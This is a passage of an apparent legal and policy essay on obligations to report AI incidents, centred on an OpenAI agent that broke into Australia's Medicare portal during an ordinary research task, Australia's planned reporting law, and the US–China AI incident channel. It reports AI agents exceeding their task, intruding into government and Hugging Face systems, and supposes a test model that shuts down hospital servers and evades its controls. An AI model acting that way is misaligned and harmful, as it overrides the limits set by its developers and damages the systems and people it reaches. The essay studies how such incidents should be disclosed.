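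The antitrust risk is more serious when companies agree on how to respond to a danger. If several developers jointly delayed their new models, they would be restricting output, even if their motive was safety. Friedman's proposed exemption, which would let rivals agree on safety practices, would be useful in such cases. For a simple warning, companies could avoid most of the legal doubt by reporting to a regulator, which could remove commercial details and alert the rest of the industry. Competition law gave OpenAI no reason to withhold anything from Services Australia, which is not its competitor.

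### The inbox

Australia was responsible for part of the delay. Nobody at Services Australia opened the email for almost 36 hours, and staff then didn't begin to validate the report until after a weekend. The portal was shut down more than five and a half days after the email arrived. The consequences were small because the agent was no longer active. An agent still spreading through government systems could have done a great deal of damage in that time.

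The agency's "low" rating probably caused further delay. The rating described the harm reasonably, since no personal data appeared to have left the portal, but it did not capture the evidence that an AI model on an ordinary research task would break into a government server without anyone asking it to. On 19 September a member of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had involved the AI Safety Institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. The staff member suggested getting some advice to the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

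McDonald had also planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent, which would have let either side postpone publication indefinitely. Recipients, like senders, can have reasons to keep an incident quiet. A short delay can be justified while a flaw is still open, but the portal had been offline for three days by then. A law that lets recipients ask for silence should set an end date for it.

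These failures suggest that a duty to notify should include requirements for the recipient. The government should name one contact point and staff it at all hours, as the nuclear accident convention requires. It should also acknowledge each notice within a fixed time. With a 24-hour limit, OpenAI would have known by the early morning of 11 September that nobody had read its email, and it could have telephoned. Each notice should go to both the system's owner, which has to fix the vulnerability, and a body that understands AI, which has to judge what the behaviour implies.

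None of this excuses OpenAI's choice of channel. Its team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September, could presumably have found the right officials in August. Even if the prime minister's office had read the email as soon as it arrived, the event would already have been 83 days old.

### What Australia decided

The government commissioned a rapid review on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered the thresholds and channels for reporting AI incidents, the obligations of AI companies, and how officials should pass information to their superiors. The review therefore examined the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's.

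On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" for matters including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The recommendation does not itself require anyone to report, but ministers announced the same day that they would legislate for mandatory reporting, with a new regulator to enforce it.

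The law firm Piper Alderman summarises the plan in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", maintain security controls during development as well as deployment, and identify and manage serious risks. They would also have to let independent evaluators examine their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. Developers that refused or delayed could face "significant penalties". The requirement for security controls during development matters because the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

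The ministers did not define an incident or say how soon "rapidly" is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue, but there is no draft law yet to check this against. If Parliament copied California's definition, which mostly requires death or injury, the new law would not cover the Medicare breach that prompted it. "Misaligned behaviour" could be too broad, because it could cover any action that a developer did not intend, including trivial ones. A duty to report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system would cover the Medicare breach and exclude most trivial cases.

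In an October letter, Parliament's joint committee on AI had already proposed to the prime minister that developers track incidents, report them promptly and comply with clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants developers to monitor risks actively and to accept embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Such evaluators might have learned about the Medicare breach in August, without waiting for the company to decide it had enough facts. Developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes.

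The committee also recommended extending "limited-use protections", so that regulators could not impose penalties based on what a company had been required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish any wrongdoing they found. The rapid review recommended exploring similar protections for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted that recommendation, but ministers did not mention such protections when they announced the new law.

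Protection of this kind matters more because the review also proposed considering a new crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that reasonable steps could have prevented. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI, saying that they had received no formal report of a crime. If the new offence existed, a company that discovered an intrusion would have to consider whether its notice might become the main evidence against it.

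Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company 10 in penalties and lost business, and that there is a 5% chance of anyone finding out otherwise. Silence is then cheaper on average unless discovery would cost the company more than 200. If limited-use protection reduced the cost of reporting to 4, reporting would be cheaper whenever discovery would cost more than 80. If better monitoring by potential victims also raised the chance of discovery to 20%, that threshold would fall to 20. The scope of the protection has to be precise, because DuPont was able to argue that a loosely worded amnesty covered years of undisclosed water data. A company that sends a vague first notice should not gain immunity for everything it later turns out to have known.

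As announced, the plan requires notice only to the government. If an agent entered a private Australian business's systems, the business would still depend on the developer or an official to tell it. Further details are due by the end of 2026, and the government intends to introduce the bill in 2027.

### The six questions

| Question | The Medicare breach | Australia's planned law |
|---|---|---|
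| Who owes the information? | OpenAI, by its own account at its discretion | Frontier developers operating in Australia; the term has no legal definition yet |
| To whom? | Services Australia in practice, through a public inbox | The Australian government; the announced plan mentions no duty to tell private victims |
| On what evidence? | OpenAI waited for more facts after recording the intrusion | An "incident", still undefined; the review suggested including misaligned behaviour |
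| What, and by when? | What the agent did and how, 83 days after the event and at least 29 after the internal record | Notice "rapidly", with no period fixed |
| What may the holder withhold? | Whatever it chose, since no rule applied | Not settled; limited-use protections would restrict how regulators use a report, not what it must contain |
| What follows a breach? | Public criticism; police opened no investigation | "Significant penalties", and perhaps criminal liability for the worst non-compliance |

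## The US–China AI incident channel and the duties of states that host AI developers

No treaty on AI obliged the United States, where OpenAI is based, to warn Australia about the agent in its Medicare portal. In September 2026 the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about such incidents. They have not said when either must use it, so a state in danger may have to rely on older rules of international law.

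### From a proposal to a promised channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The previous official talks were two years earlier (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

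Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September, the White House published the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published nearly the same sentence the next day but wrote "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

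The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The difference is harmless while both sides mean the same thing, but a government that later read "super intelligence" literally could argue that it did not have to report an ordinary AI agent's break-in to a foreign network because the agent was not intelligent enough to qualify.

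In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. He also expected the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

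The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appeared in no written statement from the meeting. It would limit how armies use AI but would not oblige anyone to report an accident. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview at length but contains no news of the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

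### What the two governments left open

In September, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) observed that the American announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify a message, or what the message should contain. In November, Bessent added the words "promptly" and "serious", but neither word sets a deadline or a threshold. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

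Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare breach would have met that condition if the portal had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, which would exclude the Medicare breach. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research as well as deliberate attacks, so hers is the only one of the three proposals that might cover a worrying test result.

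Triolo also pointed out that each government first needs a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Officials at the hotline can pass on only what their government has learned. The United States has no such federal system, and California does not have to share the reports it receives with the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, some within an hour, but those rules mainly concern damage to Chinese networks and data.

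The channel's legal force is also doubtful. On the last day of the Washington summit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. International courts have sometimes treated an informal text as binding when its wording showed that the governments intended to be bound. Even on that reading, the United States and China have promised only to establish a channel, not to send anything through it.

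Still, a working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Suppose one government finds the other's AI agents in its power grid and thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody sent them deliberately. It expects the other side to send a warning in 90% of accidents and a false excuse in 20% of deliberate attacks. The chance that the agents were sent deliberately then falls to 25% if a message arrives and rises to 92% if none does.

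These figures assume that the country whose agents escaped almost always notices. If its companies detect so few escapes that it can warn of just 30% of accidents, silence raises the estimate only to about 63%. Governments should therefore be slow to treat silence as a sign of guilt while developers are still finding months-old intrusions in their records. The message is also less useful if an attacker can easily fake it. A notice that lists the agent's servers and the times of its actions is harder to fake, because the recipient can compare the list with its own logs.

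### The agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons and went into much more detail. On 30 September 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which took effect the same day. It required each of them to do the following:

- maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons;
- notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war;
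- try at once to make the weapon harmless or destroy it;
- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if it saw signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

This is a duty to inform about unquantified risks, because an "unexplained" incident that "could" lead to war requires a message even if no one has estimated how likely war is. Under the agreement, officials were to send the message mainly over the direct line that the two governments had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

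The clause on unidentified objects would suit AI particularly well because it requires the side that sees something strange to report it, even if the object isn't its own. Hugging Face was in that position in July, when it could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Under an equivalent clause, a government that found an unknown agent in an important network would have to tell its counterpart, which could then ask the developers in its country to check whether the agent was theirs.

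The comparison is weaker in other respects. Each superpower owned its nuclear weapons and had soldiers guarding them, whereas private companies develop most frontier models and may not tell their governments about an incident. Victims may never notice an AI agent, whereas a missile shows up on radar. The 1971 agreement also contains no penalty and no procedure for settling disputes, and it covered only two countries. A similar channel between Washington and Beijing would not warn other countries, such as Australia.

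### The case for a duty without an agreement

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges every state to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many experts think there is a non-trivial chance that AI threatens humanity's existence. They do not agree on the probability, but they generally agree that it is above zero.
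2. The precautionary principle rules out waiting for scientific certainty if the possible harm is significant and delay could make it irreversible.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
4. Under human rights law, a state must protect people's lives by positive action, and not merely refrain from killing them.
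5. Taken together, these rules oblige states to act now, through regulation, to reduce the risk of extinction.

The conclusion is about regulation, and a government could impose strict safety rules without telling other countries anything. But it would at least have to make developers report dangers to it, because it can't regulate a danger it doesn't know about. A duty to warn other states needs a further premise, such as that a warning is one of the preventive measures a state may not postpone.

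The Rio Declaration applies precaution to environmental damage. In 1998, in a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body found it "less than clear" that states had accepted precaution as general or customary law, and declined to decide the question. Trade law lets a government provisionally restrict a suspect food while the evidence is incomplete, but does not require it to.

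Druzin and colleagues can reply that they rely on a general principle, a source of law that, unlike custom, requires only states' recognition and not their consistent practice. The contents of *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also include the principle's "anthropocentric origins", which suggests a further answer, that if precaution was always meant to protect people, AI is a natural subject for it.

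That makes the extension reasonable, but doesn't show that states have recognised it. The argument is safer if it rests on due diligence, because nobody then has to prove that precaution is a separate rule covering every technology. The 2011 opinion on seabed mining treated precaution as part of due diligence, so if a state owes due diligence over its AI developers, it must also take plausible signs of danger seriously.

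**People abroad.** The main global treaty protecting the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but says it protects only people on American territory. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, refused to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries because they were outside those countries' jurisdiction.

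The committee that monitors the Covenant takes a broader view. In a 2018 general comment, it wrote that states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about environmental harm in 2017. But the committee's comments do not bind states, and the United States has not joined the treaty that the court applies.

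For extinction, though, the objection hardly matters. A disaster that killed everyone would kill people inside both the United States and China, so each government's duty to its own population would require it to prevent the disaster. The right to life is also widely accepted as customary law, which binds China whether or not it ratifies the Covenant. This answer fails for smaller catastrophes that harm only people abroad. For example, the host state's duty to its own population would not protect patients in other countries if a model could disable only their hospitals.

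A probability above zero is too weak a threshold for a duty to share risk information, since almost any new technology could conceivably lead to disaster. Human rights bodies set higher thresholds. The committee's comment covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats, and the European Court usually asks whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to life.

However, neither test requires a numerical estimate of the risk. In 1991 an expert report warned that a rubbish tip in Istanbul had no protection against a methane explosion. The authorities left the neighbouring slum in place, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people. The European Court held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. It criticised the authorities for not telling the residents about the danger, and added that a warning would not have been enough without practical measures.

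The report on the tip identified a mechanism, a place and a group of people, which a survey of experts' fears about AI does not. A test showing that a particular model can escape its controls is much closer to that report. Druzin and colleagues could still argue that less evidence is needed because extinction is so grave, which is how the 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm treat a small chance of disaster. On that view, a government could not ignore the question merely because experts disagree, but it would keep a wide choice of measures. California's reporting law might count as one, since it covers loss of control, and a court would struggle to say how much more the government had to do. The argument is therefore stronger against a government that does nothing than as a case for any particular rule.

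### Whether software has "physical consequences"

The 2001 articles are more useful than the right to life when all the victims live abroad, but they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission that drafted them wanted to exclude harm from monetary and economic policies. Under its commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from it without a policy decision in between. In the commentary's example, stockpiling weapons fails this test because the weapons do harm only when somebody decides to use them.

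A model that helps a terrorist attack a hospital resembles the stockpile, since a person has to decide to misuse it. An agent that leaves its test environment and shuts down a ventilator resembles a leak from a factory, because no human decision separates the activity from the harm. A strict reader could object that the agent acts electronically and that computing has no "physical quality". I think that objection gives the electronic route too much weight relative to the patient's injury, but no court has ruled on it. Damage that never reaches the physical world, such as deleted bank records, fits the articles least well.

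The older customary rule has no such limit. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Whether that rule applies to cyber operations has long been disputed.

### The dispute over cyber due diligence

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation. In 2021 the United States said that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general obligation, and Britain took a similar view. The American position is especially important for AI because many frontier developers are American.

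The second *Tallinn Manual*, a 2017 guide by independent lawyers to the law on cyber operations, treats due diligence as binding. But its version mostly requires a state to stop an operation that is under way or that somebody has taken material steps to launch. It rejects a general duty to monitor networks or prevent future attacks. A worrying test result in a closed laboratory would not trigger its rule.

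Environmental law requires a state to assess a dangerous project before it starts, so the choice between the environmental and cyber models matters for AI. The cyber lawyers had good reason for restraint, because a government cannot inspect all the traffic that crosses its territory without enormous expense and intrusive surveillance. But training a frontier AI system takes vast computing power at a small number of known companies, which a regulator can visit as it would a chemical plant. The environmental model therefore fits frontier AI development better, while the cyber model suits an agent that is already loose on the internet.

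### What a host state should know, do and reveal

In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. If courts applied the same standard to AI, a state that hosts AI developers would have difficulty claiming it was unaware of the risk after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's published report and a series of public warnings. It could more easily claim that it did not know about an unpublished test.

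Reports to regulators make it harder for a country to claim that it did not know about a risk. International law generally treats the acts of a country's regional authorities as the country's own. Another country could therefore argue that the United States knew about a warning held by California's Office of Emergency Services, even if nobody had forwarded it to Washington.

Due diligence also covers private companies. In the Pulp Mills case, the court said that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. For AI, a host state would need at least to require developers to report dangerous findings, have officials who can understand the reports, and have the power to order containment. The United States and China have the means to do all of this. A small country that only hosts a foreign company's data centre might reasonably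 do less, though it may be the only state able to switch the servers off.

National security is the most likely reason a host state would withhold a warning. A model that can break into hospitals could also be useful to an intelligence agency, and disclosing it would tell a rival something about the host's progress. Under the 2001 articles' exception for national security, the host could withhold the method of attack, the model's design and any plans for using it. It would have a much weaker case for hiding that a class of hospital equipment is at risk, because the people running the equipment need to know this to protect it.

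The harm secrecy can do became clear in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts. The worm exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly kept secret for years for its own use. After somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, the agency reportedly alerted Microsoft, which released a patch 59 days before the attack. Many hospitals had not installed it. Telling Microsoft was necessary, but hospitals also needed an urgent warning from someone they would listen to.

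### A model that might disable foreign hospitals

Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model on copies of ordinary business networks. The model's task is only to map the networks, but in 3 of 20 runs it finds a server holding patient records and shuts the server down. Hospitals in 30 countries, including China, use the same software. The developer has kept the model off the internet.

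The test does not give the probability of a disaster. Even the rate in the laboratory is uncertain, since 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. Nobody knows whether the method would work against a real hospital with backups and trained staff, or whether the model will ever leave the developer's control. But the developer knows the mechanism, the software and the likely harm.

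The US–China channel probably does not oblige the American government to notify anyone. No hospital has closed and no agent has entered a Chinese system, so the test meets neither Chan's description of an incident nor Triolo's. Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour in research would cover it, but the governments have not adopted her definition. The other 29 countries have no access to the channel. The American government may not even know about the test, because California's law might not require the developer to report it.

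Under customary international law, the host state's duties depend on what its government knows and whether the model is secure. Once officials have the result, due diligence requires them to check that the model is contained and assess the danger to other countries. If a significant risk remains, they must notify the states whose hospitals use the software and consult them about protective measures. This is the better reading of how the prevention rules apply, but the United States could respond that no binding duty exists in cyberspace. If the developer can show that the model is safely contained, the host probably has no duty to notify, although another company may soon build a similar model.

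A treaty modelled on the 1986 nuclear convention would have a gap at the same point. It would demand a warning as soon as the model escaped, even before it reached a hospital, but would not cover the test, because no accident would have begun. To reach the test, the drafters would have to borrow the two-out-of-four rule from the International Health Regulations. An AI version might ask:

1. Could the behaviour kill people or stop an essential service?
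2. Did the model act without instructions or evade its controls?
3. Are the systems at risk also in use in other countries?
4. Is there serious doubt about the developer's ability to contain the model?

For the hospital test, the answer to all three questions is clearly yes, so the host state would have to give notice within, say, 24 hours, and no official would need to estimate a probability.

| What has happened | US–China channel | Custom | Treaty copied from 1986 | Treaty with the four questions |
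|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model shuts down a copy of a hospital system and stays contained | Probably nothing | Assessment; notice if a significant risk remains | Nothing | Notice within 24 hours |
| The model escapes, but no hospital has suffered | Arguably a warning to China | Prompt notice to states at risk, though the United States could dispute the duty | Immediate notice | Notice within 24 hours, with updates |
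| A hospital abroad loses its records | A warning if the hospital is Chinese, on most proposed definitions | Immediate notice and action to stop the model | Immediate notice, with updates | Notice within 24 hours, with updates |

The first message should name the affected software, describe what hospital staff would see, state whether the model is contained, list what the developer doesn't know and give a contact who answers at any hour. The technical details should go only to the software's maker and to national cybersecurity agencies that can help with repairs. If the list of vulnerable hospitals would help attackers, the host state could tell each government only about its own hospitals.

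### The prospects for a treaty

In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers meeting in Venice called for governments to coordinate through domestic AI safety authorities on incident reporting, contingency plans and warning signs that would prompt action. A notification treaty would need a body to receive the notices, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The network of national AI safety institutes could receive them at first, though it does not include every country that might be at risk.

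The United States and China disagree about how AI should be governed internationally. China says the United Nations should play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

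A notification treaty would be much less restrictive than arms control because it would not limit what anyone may build. The United States and China could begin by defining what counts as an incident for their own channel, then offer other countries the same warnings. They could do this without first settling the argument about global regulation. Both would have to accept that they will sometimes send a rival a false alarm or an embarrassing disclosure.

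### The six questions

| Question | US–China channel | Custom applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the information? | The two governments, though neither has clearly promised to use the channel | The state that hosts the developer, and perhaps the one that hosts its servers |
| To whom? | Each other | States likely to suffer significant harm |
| On what evidence? | An "incident", still undefined | A significant risk that the host knows or should know about; some states dispute the duty for cyber harm |
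| What, and by when? | A "prompt" warning, according to Bessent, with no agreed content or deadline | The danger and the available protective measures, in time for others to act |
| What may the holder withhold? | Not settled | Data vital to national security, while sharing as much as possible |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing beyond distrust | Responsibility under international law, if a victim can find a court with jurisdiction |
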